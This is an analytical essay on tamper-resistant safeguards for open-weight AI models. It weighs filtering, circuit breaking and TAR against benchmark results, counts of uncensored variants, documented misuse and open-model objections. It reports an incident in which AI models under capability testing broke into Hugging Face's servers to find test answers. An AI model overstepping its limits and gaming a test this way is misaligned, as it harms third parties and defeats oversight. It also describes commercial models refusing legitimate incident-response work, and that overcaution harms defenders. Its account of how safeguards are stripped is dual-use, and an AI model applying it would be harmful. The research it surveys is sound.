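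The laboratory could still supply its own papers in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. But the laboratory would have to find the right papers first, and the model would have little background knowledge for evaluating them.

A weapon builder could do the same, so the researchers added another safeguard, called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of the blocked subject. The model then resisted answering even when the answer was in the abstract, so the vaccine laboratory would also have lost the use of it for its own papers. The combined safeguards still failed against some attacks.

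### Whole sciences and narrow topics

In their March 2026 survey, Casper and colleagues also conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. The details of the filter seem to matter too, since a test of filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss found it ineffective.

O'Brien and colleagues examined this difference using two 1.7-billion-parameter models that another team had trained, one of them on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the other. They hypothesize that technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small proportion of documents, so a developer can remove its sources, whereas a model needs no precise facts to be rude or to attempt a harmful request. This explanation fits the results so far.

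Casper and colleagues also report that filtering has not produced durable safeguards for niche scientific topics, which makes it harder to reconcile with openness. The vaccine laboratory would want the developer to remove as little virology as possible, perhaps only papers about making viruses more dangerous. But the evidence that filtering is durable comes from removing a much broader field. A developer may have to choose between a narrow filter that a user can soon overcome and a broad one that removes much legitimate science.

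In cybersecurity the trade-off could be worse, because attack and defence are closely connected. The survey leaves open whether filtering can separate them, and whether removing data on one subject can have substantial unintended effects on others. The benchmark averages of O'Brien and colleagues are reassuring on the second question, but only for one field of biology, one model size and a handful of tests.

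### Tests by people who did not build the defence

According to Casper and colleagues, developers of hardening methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but outside testers find that they withstand only several hundred steps. This discrepancy can arise without carelessness, because a defence can hold against the attacks its developers simulated and fail when someone changes the training settings, as Li and colleagues found. TAR's developers also found that results were consistent over 500 steps but varied from run to run at 1,000.

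Different studies also use different models, attacks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same procedure to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. Five were hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose weights had been published by the developers of each hardening method. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering, searched for effective settings for each, and scored how fully the modified models answered harmful requests, from 0 to 1. A model counted as successfully modified only if it kept at least 90 per cent of its previous score on MMLU-Pro, another test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that loses its general abilities is less useful to an attacker.

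All 21 models reached at least 0.74 under their most effective attacks. The ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88 and the TAR version 0.76, a modest improvement. But even before any attack, the TAR version scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 of the 27 lost percentage points to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers.

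They also rebuilt seven hardening methods and applied each to three models. Two of the methods, CTRL and T-Vaccine, destroyed most of what the Llama models knew, reducing their MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.10. They provided little protection, as these models still averaged at least 0.70 on harmful requests after malicious tampering. Four other methods made almost no difference to that average on two of the three models. TAR reduced it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others.

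Part of the damage may come from poor settings. Hossain and colleagues had used each method's default settings, so they tuned two of the methods and measured the effects again. The loss of general ability shrank in five cases out of six. With Booster, for instance, the MMLU-Pro loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 14 points to 8. But tuning didn't make the methods effective against a full-strength attack, after which every version still scored at least 0.82.

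*TAMPERBENCH* does not show how well hardened models learn harmless tasks. Two of its nine kinds of tampering are harmless fine-tuning, but the researchers scored the results on harmful answers and MMLU-Pro. They did not report whether a hardened model learned the harmless task as well as an ordinary one, or how quickly. They also concentrated on refusal-based safeguards and did not test filtered models, so their discouraging results do not apply to O'Brien and colleagues' method.

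### Who bears the cost of a weak safeguard

A safeguard that can be removed in a few hundred fine-tuning steps restricts the vaccine laboratory very little, but it also does little to stop a weapon builder. If both need the same knowledge and have similar resources, a safeguard will hinder them to a similar degree.

The side effects are different, because they are in the weights from the start and affect people who have no interest in the blocked subject. A hospital that downloads a TAR model and never asks it about viruses still gets a model that answers fewer questions correctly. Removing the safeguard might not restore the lost knowledge. The licence lets the hospital repair the damage by further training, but that would cost money, and an ordinary model is free to download. If enough users choose the ordinary model, the hardened one will protect very few people.

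The common complaint about lost freedom is therefore slightly misplaced for most current methods. Users of a model hardened by CTRL or T-Vaccine have lost relatively little ability to remove its safeguards. They have more reason to complain that the developer gave them a poor starting point. Under a strict reading of the open-source definitions, a poor starting point doesn't make a model any less open. But people modify a model to build on what it already knows, so a model that knows much less is worth less to modify.

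Weak hardening can still help some users. Harmless fine-tuning often weakens an ordinary model's refusals, which would be a problem for a hospital offering a chatbot to patients. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, a hardened model called CRL gave somewhat less harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning than the ordinary version did, with an average harmfulness score of 0.26 against 0.35, and it kept its general ability. It was no better than the ordinary model against malicious tampering. In a milder test, with at most 64 training steps and 2 per cent harmful data, a tuned version of Booster reduced one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. These conditions are similar to a company accidentally including a few bad documents in its training data. A safeguard that fails against a determined attacker may still be worth having against such accidents, and the company can still remove it.

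Data filtering has little or no effect on general benchmark scores, so most users lose little, and the safeguard is considerably harder to overcome. It mainly hinders people who work in or near the filtered field, and it hinders them more because the model never learned the material. A developer who filters out virology inconveniences far fewer people than one who uses TAR, but those people include vaccine laboratory staff.

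No one has yet measured how close to the filtered field a user can work before the difficulty becomes noticeable. Researchers could train the filtered and ordinary models on harmless subjects progressively closer to the blocked one, such as cardiology, immunology and vaccine design, and record how quickly each model learns. This would be cheap by the field's standards. O'Brien and colleagues did their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000, but each of their longest fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two processors.

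## What people do with the ability to modify weights

Experiments can measure how much hardening slows a particular kind of training, but how much this hinders users also depends on who wants to do that training and why. Many people who benefit from open weights never change them, because they only want to run a model privately or study its internals.

### Research that inspects a model and research that changes it

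In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering, under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. R1 performed nearly as well as the best commercial models of the time, whose weights outsiders could not obtain. Casper and colleagues credit the release with making independent safety research on near-frontier models possible. One of their examples is the work of Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. Without changing R1's weights, Goodfire trained a separate network to sort records of R1's internal activity into patterns that people could recognise, and adjusted some of those patterns while R1 was running to see how its answers changed.

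Most research that depends on the freedom to inspect a model could continue if tamper resistance were limited to weapons-related biology. The exception is research on the blocked subject, because a model trained on filtered data has little knowledge of viruses to study, and with circuit breaking a researcher would be studying the safeguard instead of the knowledge underneath.

Global locks could interfere with inspection more widely. Sakamoto and colleagues' lock still lets people inspect the model by recording its activity as it runs. But some interpretability methods also calculate how a small change in each internal value would affect the answer. That calculation needs a lot of memory, as training does, so the lock would probably make these methods computationally demanding too.

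In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) opposes special legal treatment for open-source AI but lists several benefits of open models for researchers, including stable experiments, reproducibility, interpretability and cheap customisation. Only customisation clearly requires changing the weights. A company may update or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but a researcher who keeps a copy of a model can repeat an experiment on it years later, and a tamper-resistant model works as well for this as an ordinary one.

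Other research, including nearly all research on hardening, requires changing the weights. Tamirisa et al. and Hossain et al. could test their defences only because Meta had released Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a form that anyone could fine-tune. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) argues that a realistic assessment of an open-weight model's risks must include attempts to tamper with it, as OpenAI's did before it released gpt-oss, and that too few developers make such attempts.

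Hardening does not really obstruct these tests, because they measure resistance. If a tester trains a model on virology for 10,000 steps and it learns little, that is a useful result. Hardening is a bigger problem for researchers who need a model that already has the dangerous knowledge, for example to check whether a new unlearning method can suppress it. If every capable open-weight model lacked that knowledge, they would have to train their own or ask a developer for the ordinary weights. There are probably few such researchers, and many work at institutions that a developer could vet, so lending them the weights seems feasible. A global lock, however, would affect every researcher who fine-tunes models.

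### R1 1776

For reasons unrelated to safety, R1 often avoided questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China or repeated the government's position. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a version it had fine-tuned to answer such questions. Perplexity's announcement compared how the two models answered a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original model responded with official statements about Taiwan, while the modified one discussed the likely effects on the company. Perplexity said that the fine-tuning covered about 300 censored topics and that the model still reasoned about as well as before.

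R1 1776, Perplexity's modified version of R1, is a good example of a legitimate reason to remove refusals, because the company stated its purpose openly and published the result. Perplexity had a commercial interest in the model and ran the tests itself. But people without the skill or hardware to retrain a model of R1's size could download the modified weights, so the freedom to modify a model can also benefit users who never modify one themselves.

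Perplexity could still have removed DeepSeek's political refusals if the model had resisted only modifications related to biological weapons, but not if it had effectively resisted all modification. DeepSeek could also have tried to make the refusals themselves tamper-resistant, but neither TAR nor filtering has worked well on refusals, and a filter for facts about a particular protest would probably be too narrow to last.

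Users like Perplexity are protected only while tamper-resistance methods remain weak. A technique that could make a model permanently refuse to discuss nerve agents could presumably also make it permanently refuse to discuss Taiwan. Resistance limited to certain domains is compatible with work like Perplexity's only if the developer chooses those domains with some restraint, and nothing in the technique ensures that.

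### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the servers of the model-sharing company Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The security team wanted to use language models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

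Hugging Face first tried commercial models that run on their developers' servers. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

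Hugging Face does not mention fine-tuning GLM-5.2 or removing any refusals from it, so this episode is not clear evidence for the freedom to modify a model. Some copies of the model differ slightly from the original. For example, NVIDIA (2026) had published a compressed version on 25 June that stores many of the weights less precisely to save memory. But NVIDIA did no further training, and its version scored 89.4 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 89.5 before compression. Even if the security team had used a copy like this, it would have been running essentially the model that Z.ai released.

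Hugging Face benefited from being able to run a capable model on its own machines. The company says this also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log from leaving its systems. Users can get both benefits from weights alone. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) calls GLM-5.2 "open-source", but NVIDIA lists its training data as undisclosed, so the model probably does not meet the Open Source AI Definition.

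Tamper resistance by itself would have made no difference to the investigation. The security team might never have noticed if GLM-5.2 had been just as capable but impossible to fine-tune. A model trained without hacking material would have been a more serious problem, because it might have analyzed the log poorly. The team could hardly have trained a 753-billion-parameter model on the subject in the middle of an attack, so the missing knowledge would have harmed people who had no wish to modify the model.

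If GLM-5.2 had also refused to read the log, the team could have looked for a copy with the refusals removed, or removed them itself, unless the model had been well hardened against such changes. In that case, the team would have been in the same position as with the commercial models. This makes a fairly strong case for being able to modify weights in computer security, even though Hugging Face apparently did not need to do so this time.

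Developers can also make exceptions for defenders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's trusted access programme for cyber defence. The security training organisation SANS argues that an exception process cannot replace a model the team has already tested, and advises defenders to test an open-weight model before they need one. Hugging Face gives similar advice but adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

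Hugging Face did not know at first whether the attacker was using a commercial model or an open-weight one without restrictions. The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models, including an unreleased one. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and had reduced the refusals that normally stop them from writing attack code. The models broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Safeguards in open-weight models would not have prevented this attack.

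### How many uncensored variants there are

Anyone who wants a model without refusals can usually download one that somebody else has modified. In November 2025 Casper searched Hugging Face for the words "uncensored" and "abliterated", two common labels for such models, and found about 7,000. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by an AI security company, found 12,360 repositories associated with the removal of safeguards, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. A repository is a page of files on the site, and the same underlying model may appear in several of them. The total breaks down as follows:

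| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Merges of several models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

The difference between 7,000 and 12,360 does not measure growth, because the two counts used different methods. Casper did a simple search, while 10a Labs used dozens of search terms in several languages, checked everything that certain prolific accounts had published, and had a language model classify the results. That model rejected 5,367 of the 17,727 candidates as false positives. Searching by name can also miss relevant models, such as R1 1776, which had refusals removed but has neither of Casper's search terms in its name.

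A third count used a broader definition of "uncensored", covering any model without proper safeguards, including those that never had any. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 such models by tracing which models and datasets each one came from. The team tested a random sample of 84 and found them all uncensored. The most popular model in the count, with more than 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral released without moderation mechanisms. It makes sense to include such a model when studying which ones criminals could use, but its downloads don't measure how many people want to remove safeguards.

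The great majority of models published on Hugging Face apparently have nothing to do with removing refusals. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers about 2 million models on the site, and 12,360 is about 0.6 per cent of that. The share among language models must be higher, because many of the 2 million do other things, such as recognising images or speech.

Download figures are a poor guide to how much people use these models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) says historical download data is prone to large variations and features that its researchers could not explain, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) warns that the public figures are less precise than Hugging Face's internal ones, which leave out duplicates. Even exact figures would not measure use, because an automated test might download a model every night without anyone reading its answers, while a company might download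 it once and serve thousands of customers. Lin and colleagues mention a chat service, Muah.AI, that reportedly had more than 14,000 active users.

The number of compressed copies is misleading for a similar reason. Three accounts made 52 per cent of them. One of the three has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 364 of them in the uncensored group. Those 364 copies are mostly a by-product of converting nearly everything. Another account takes requests from the public, so its copies are better evidence of demand.

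### What people build with them

Applications are better evidence of use. 10a Labs found 1,643 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37 per cent of them, and security tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each. The document programs are slightly surprising. Their developers may have wanted to avoid refusals halfway through a large batch of files, but the study does not establish that.

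10a Labs classified 411 of the applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. It classified the rest as ambiguous, because people could use them for either legitimate or harmful purposes. The study therefore gives a rough figure for openly malicious projects, but it does not show how many projects were legitimate or how many people used any of them. GitHub users can bookmark projects they like by giving them stars, and the applications had about 11,600 stars in total. That is an average of about seven each, so most probably had a small audience.

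A single model can serve very different purposes. The company Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model and sells access to it. On GitHub, 77 projects use either that model or the company's service. They include coding assistants, security tools, and at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. The model's name and download figures don't indicate which of these uses a person had in mind.

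These figures also suggest that hardening might reduce the supply of uncensored variants. Before November 2025, people published about 89 original variants a month. After a tool automated most of the work, the rate rose to about 338. Many people will evidently remove refusals only if it takes little skill, so even modest resistance might discourage a good number of them.

Tamper resistance that reduced the number of model variants might not reduce their use. Other people made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of a single account's 192 original models, and one family of models powers 30 per cent of the applications. If resistance stopped amateurs but not the most skilled producers, everyone else would have almost the same choice of models. The number of new applications also began to rise in mid-2025, before the automated tool appeared, when uncensored models became easier to install. Ease of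 installation seems to have mattered more than the number of variants.

Producers can also switch to another developer's model. Chinese models accounted for 1 per cent of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes the change to the wide availability of Alibaba's Qwen models, not to a preference for Chinese ones. If Alibaba effectively hardened its next model, many producers would probably use a rival's. Alibaba would then have restricted its own users without much reducing the overall supply of uncensored models.

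### Documented harm

The most serious documented harm comes from image models. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. They cite a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, that offenders favour open models because they can run them offline on their own devices. Nobody can moderate the output of a model run this way or detect the crime as it happens. Hugging Face relied on the same privacy when it kept stolen credentials on its own machines. Hardening would not remove that privacy, but it might make the models less useful to offenders.

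Other sexual images cause harm too. Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face Reportedly Plagued With AI Models Generating Adult Deepfakes*, reports that researchers investigated models on the site and found that a majority would generate non-consensual deepfakes, which are fake images of real people. This finding is about what the models can do and doesn't include the number of victims.

A safeguard against child abuse material would be easier to justify than one against virology, which vaccine laboratories have legitimate reasons to train models on. Ordinary developers have no legitimate reason to train a model on child abuse material, and possessing it is a serious crime in many countries. The technical problem is harder, since the hardening methods that Li and colleagues found unreliable were mostly for image models. A developer might also have to exclude lawful adult content, because the model could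 combine it with ordinary pictures of children, and this would restrict legal users of image models.

Most of the evidence on language models is about what people offer to others. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on uncensored models, for purposes ranging from sexual role-play to writing malicious code. They also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums, where experienced users taught beginners to build their own alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. Casper and colleagues cite separate research on open-weight models that people had fine-tuned for malicious tasks. These findings show that some people modify models for crime, but not how many crimes resulted or whether an ordinary model would have served the criminals nearly as well.

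The figures also mix quite different activities. Lin and colleagues include sexual role-play and storytelling among the four "cybercriminal activities" they study. Some of the role-play they found involved children, but sexual fiction about adults is lawful in many countries. Treating all 52 applications as evidence of serious crime would overstate the problem, and hardening a model against everything on the list would block a good deal of legal writing.

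Licences did not prevent much of this. At least 25.5 per cent of the open-source uncensored models behind the web applications were used in ways that broke their licence terms. This gives developers who are serious about preventing misuse a reason to consider technical measures.

However, the technical measures that work best do not address the harms in these studies. The most durable safeguard so far is O'Brien and colleagues' filter, which covers biology relevant to weapons, while the documented misuse consists mainly of sexual images, fraud and hacking. Applying that filter to every open-weight model would not have prevented most of this misuse, nor would it have hindered Perplexity's work on R1 or Hugging Face's analysis of its log. Developers who filter out virology want to prevent a rare catastrophe, and counts of repositories would not reveal that danger until it was too late. The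 counts also reveal little about the people such a filter restricts, since a vaccine laboratory that fine-tunes a model on virology papers has no need to publish it.

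## Objections from users and open-model advocates, and the replies

People who make and use uncensored models have explained why they want to be able to change a model, and advocates of open models have raised other objections. Most of them were writing about refusals, closed models or proposed bans, and very few discussed tamper resistance itself, so only some of their arguments count against the eight-billion-parameter model that its developer hardened against use for biological weapons.

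### Hartford's four arguments

In 2023 Eric Hartford released uncensored versions of several open-weight models and defended them in the essay *Uncensored Models*. The original developers had fine-tuned raw models on text from ChatGPT to teach them to hold conversations. Some of that text contained refusals, so the new models learned to refuse too. Hartford thought they had also picked up the outlook of American popular culture, with a liberal and progressive bias. Users in other countries had not chosen that outlook, and the developers may not have either.

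Hartford first argues that no single set of values suits everyone. He wrote that Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and every other interest group each deserve their own model. A reader commented that refusals are fairly easy to spot, but asked how Hartford could identify a "biased" answer without replacing it with another bias. This is a fair criticism of his method, but it somewhat supports his wider point, because people have more reason to want a choice of models if nobody can make a neutral one.

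The argument has little force against the example model. The groups Hartford lists disagree about politics, sex and religion, but none of them needs a model that can help spread a lethal virus, and each could still train the example model to share its views. The argument is much stronger against hardening refusals on contested subjects, such as those Perplexity removed from R1. It is also strong against a global lock, which would leave everyone with the developer's values.

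His second argument is that refusals block legitimate work. Novelists need villains who do terrible things, some adults enjoy erotic role-play, and people are curious. Members of the Reddit forum in *Open AI in the Wild* gave similar reasons, and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) adds professional uses. A security executive mentioned catching criminals, and a terrorism researcher suggested that police might simulate attacks.

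Most of these uses require a model that doesn't refuse, but few require detailed knowledge of weapons. A novelist can write a convincing bioterrorist without a working laboratory protocol. Curiosity is an exception, and Hartford defends it by saying that wanting to know how to build a bomb is different from building one and that the knowledge itself is legal. His objection does apply to a model trained on filtered data, which will give worse answers to someone who merely wonders how viruses become more transmissible. The best reply is that a developer who publishes weights cannot tell curious people from dangerous ones, and that the curious lose very little compared with the possible victims. That reply is much weaker for a vaccine laboratory, whose work could save lives. Hartford doesn't mention such a case, although it would have been his best example against a safeguard limited to weapons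 knowledge.

The third argument is about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Hartford says his toaster, car, lighter and knife do what he wants, and he doesn't see why a model on his own machine should argue with him. The usual reply is that owning something doesn't include a right to hurt other people with it. Hartford seems to agree, since he tells his readers that they are responsible for what they do with his models, as they would be with a knife or a car. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when to intervene. Societies generally let people own knives and punish those who stab someone. They are more likely to restrict access to explosives and dangerous pathogens, because punishing someone after mass deaths does little to remedy the harm.

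The ownership objection also applies more strongly to some hardening methods than to others. A model that has never learned virology answers its owner's virology questions badly rather than refusing them. A model with hardened refusals is closer to what Hartford complains about, because it has the knowledge but refuses to provide it, and it resists the owner's attempts to change that. A global lock is even worse for an owner who only wants to train the model on discharge summaries.

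Hartford's last argument is that people who want to build their own alignment need an unaligned model to build it on. He worked this way himself, removing refusals from the training conversations and fine-tuning the raw model again rather than taking refusals out of a finished model. A global lock on the raw model would have stopped him, but data filtering need not interfere. A developer could leave weapons-related biology out of the original training, publish the raw model with no refusals, and let users add whatever values they like. That would give Hartford nearly everything he asks for. He accepts that public chat services should resist giving out bomb instructions, so his main complaint is that users cannot choose.

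### "There will always be bad actors"

Members of the Reddit forum also wanted to fine-tune models freely and thought the risk of misuse was low. They argued that bad actors will exist whatever models are available, so regulation cannot solve the problem. *Open AI in the Wild* draws on a close reading of 134 posts and 2,270 comments, which is enough to identify the arguments people make but not to estimate how many people accept them.

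The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concedes part of this. It says that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and its concern is with the few who are highly motivated. A safeguard may still stop some people even if it doesn't stop determined attackers, and the supply of uncensored variants did rise sharply once a tool made them easy to produce. But someone serious about building a biological weapon is probably less likely to give up than a hobbyist who wants an uncensored chatbot, so a safeguard that deters only casual users would restrict the wrong people.

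Some forum members also warned that if trusted sites such as Hugging Face had to remove models, people would get them from unknown sources that might have tampered with the files. This is a good argument against bans but a weaker one against hardening, because a hardened model can stay on Hugging Face. Users who want an unhardened copy might still look elsewhere.

### Whether openness comes in degrees

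OpenForum Europe, a Brussels think tank that promotes open technology, welcomed the Open Source AI Definition largely because it treats open source as "a binary" rather than "a gradient". The test is whether people have the four freedoms. The worry is open-washing, because if a model could be 60 per cent open, almost any company could call its model partly open. Anyone who takes this view will be reluctant to call a model "open except for biology".

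The think tank doesn't discuss tamper resistance, and its two requirements have slightly different implications for it. One is "access and permission to modify the AI model", which the example model provides. The other is enough information about the training data for people to understand the model and, for instance, find an unwanted bias and work out how to remove it. Under a global lock, they could do that and still be unable to remove the bias, but if resistance were limited to weapons-related biology, they could fix almost any bias they found.

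Other writers reject a strict division between open and closed models. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) coined the term "open spectrum AI" for systems that are free and publicly available to some degree. *Beyond the Binary* proposes release in tiers, with developers opening a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks effectively.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The open-source label needs a cut-off so that buyers and regulators know whether it applies, but a developer deciding what to publish has many options between fully open and fully closed. Someone could consistently refuse to call the example model open source and still think that its developer was right to release it and that it is far more useful to the public than a closed model. Under the binary view, a hardened model can lose the label, but that is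 not an argument against hardening. The remaining disagreement is about whether blocking one subject is enough to disqualify a model. OpenForum Europe accepts that the line may occasionally need clarifying in new contexts, and this is probably one of them.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a program that automatically removes refusals from models, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. He said this creates a stifling intellectual climate in which he doesn't want to work. According to Michigan Public, he was talking about the big companies with closed models. Tamper-resistance would let developers make the same kind of decision for copies on other people's computers, where users have until now been able to overrule it.

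Supporters of stronger safeguards have a similar complaint. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers use their own judgement, without shared standards, to decide whether to release a model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and did not present comparable tests. If developers can't agree on how to test for danger, they are unlikely to agree on which subjects a model should resist learning.

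Governments may also want to influence which subjects tamper-resistant models block. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that when Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source in July, he also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance the two. Tamper resistance could appeal to a government that wants both, and such a government might forbid subjects well beyond weapons.

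One reply is to let someone other than the developer list the subjects to exclude from training data. Özcan and colleagues mention the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific advisers regularly assess how new technologies affect the chemical weapons treaty. A body like that could recommend what to exclude. Nearly every country has joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so a developer who hardens a model against that use is not just imposing a private preference. But the treaty doesn't specify which virology papers a model may be trained on, and a committee would find it as hard as a developer does to separate vaccine research from weapons work.

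Publishing the blocklist would help whoever writes it. When O'Brien and colleagues disclosed a sample of theirs, anyone could see that it contained "inactivated vaccine" and object. If the list were secret, users would notice only that the model was oddly bad at immunology. But a developer who publishes the list is still free to ignore users' objections.

### When the same technique protects revenue

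Many advocates suspect that safety is an excuse for protecting profits. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent supporter of open models, accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as requests for detailed directions for harming people. But in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026) he writes that a meaningful fraction of AI safety work now aims at regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour established companies. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports an older version of this suspicion. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected everyone to realise within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise, but other observers noticed that companies had become secretive at about the time their models became economically useful.

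A proposal called OML gives this suspicion a concrete form. The letters stand for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", and the loyalty is to the model's owner, not to the person running it. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, want people to be able to download a model and run it on their own machines, but only with the owner's permission for each use. In the ideal version, it works as follows:

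1. The user has a question x, computes a coded summary of it, h(x), and sends the summary to the owner.
2. If the owner approves, the owner combines the summary with a secret key k to make a permission token, p = σ(h(x), k).
3. The user runs the model on the question and the token together. With a valid token, the answer must be within a small distance of what the ordinary model would give. Without one, it must be further away than that, so in practice the answer is poor.

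Each token is tied to one question, so the user needs a new token for every question. The owner can charge for tokens, refuse them for questions that break a safety policy, or do both.

A user who has the weights could find and delete a simple check at the start of the program. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to entangle the check with the model's calculations so thoroughly that removing it would take as much computing as training the model again. This form of tamper resistance protects the owner's control over how the model is used. The token system serves both safety and revenue, which the researchers treat as separate goals.

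Nobody has built the ideal version. Cheng and colleagues proved that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted queries, but that a secure scheme is possible if a very strong method of scrambling programs works for the model in question. They also showed that the owner has to cap the number of permitted answers to keep the model secure, because users can train a copy on those answers. Their more modest prototype, OML 1.0, puts identifying fingerprints in a model and relies on financial incentives to discourage unauthorised use. They call this "next-day security".

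OML's proponents argue that open release is hard to sustain when developers earn nothing from it. A hospital could use an OML model on patient records without sending them to anyone, while still paying the developer. That would be better than a closed service, but compared with a model under Apache 2.0, the hospital would lose the most basic of the four freedoms, because it could no longer run the model whenever it wanted. Casper and colleagues say that some related schemes, including encrypted models that need the developer's help with every input, are not open-weight releases in the traditional sense because users cannot run the full model independently, and the same is true of OML.

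Advocates can reasonably conclude from OML that they should not take a developer's safety motive on trust. But a developer who filters out virology cannot easily charge for it, because the knowledge is missing from every copy, including those for paying customers. A developer with a secret key, a token system or a trainable version of a locked model does have something to sell. Lock-in is therefore a serious objection to global locks, and to TAR when the developer keeps the ordinary weights, but a fairly weak objection to data filtering.

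### Concentrated power and displaced risk

Weidmann worries most about power. He told NPR that if the powerful have unrestricted models and nobody else does, the existing power structure will be locked in forever. Ben Brooks makes a more economic version of the argument in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). If the best models are only available as paid services, he argues, businesses and public agencies will depend on tools they can't inspect, adapt or control, which he calls "digital feudalism". Elizabeth Seger, lead author of a 2023 paper arguing that some future models would be too dangerous to open, also takes this concern seriously. She sees preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models, according to a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

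Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that restricting access may make the world less safe. Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and that 30 of them offer the processors AI needs. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the computing power of the world's large AI clusters. Most other countries can't train a leading model, but they can download one and adapt it. If governments block this without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to use models secretly, depend more on foreign cloud services, or turn to providers outside Western regulation, all of which make it harder to see what they are doing.

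The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Gomes points to the smuggling of AI chips after the United States restricted their export, including one network that moved at least $160 million worth of them. Weights are much easier to smuggle than chips, so the prediction is plausible, but people might not bother to smuggle a model when a slightly worse one is freely available. Gomes also argues that restricting open weights would leave much of the fine-tuning problem in place. Qi and colleagues had earlier compromised the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can monitor or close that service, unlike a developer whose weights are public.

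Brooks and Gomes are mainly arguing against withholding models. Anyone can still get a hardened model and run it without the developer's permission, so it doesn't create the dependence they describe. Supporters of tamper resistance cite the same benefits of open models. In a talk about TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues praise open weights for reducing the concentration of power, then warn that publishing a model also gives it to terrorist groups and death cults. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats tamper resistance as a key goal for open-weight models, but acknowledges that some models could concentrate a great deal of power if only closed versions existed.

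The objection about power still applies to a global lock. A health ministry in a poor country could run a locked model but would struggle to adapt it to local languages and laws, which is much of the reason Gomes wants such countries to have the weights. The objection applies less to the example model. If only governments and a few laboratories keep models that contain knowledge of biological weapons, most people would probably accept that inequality.

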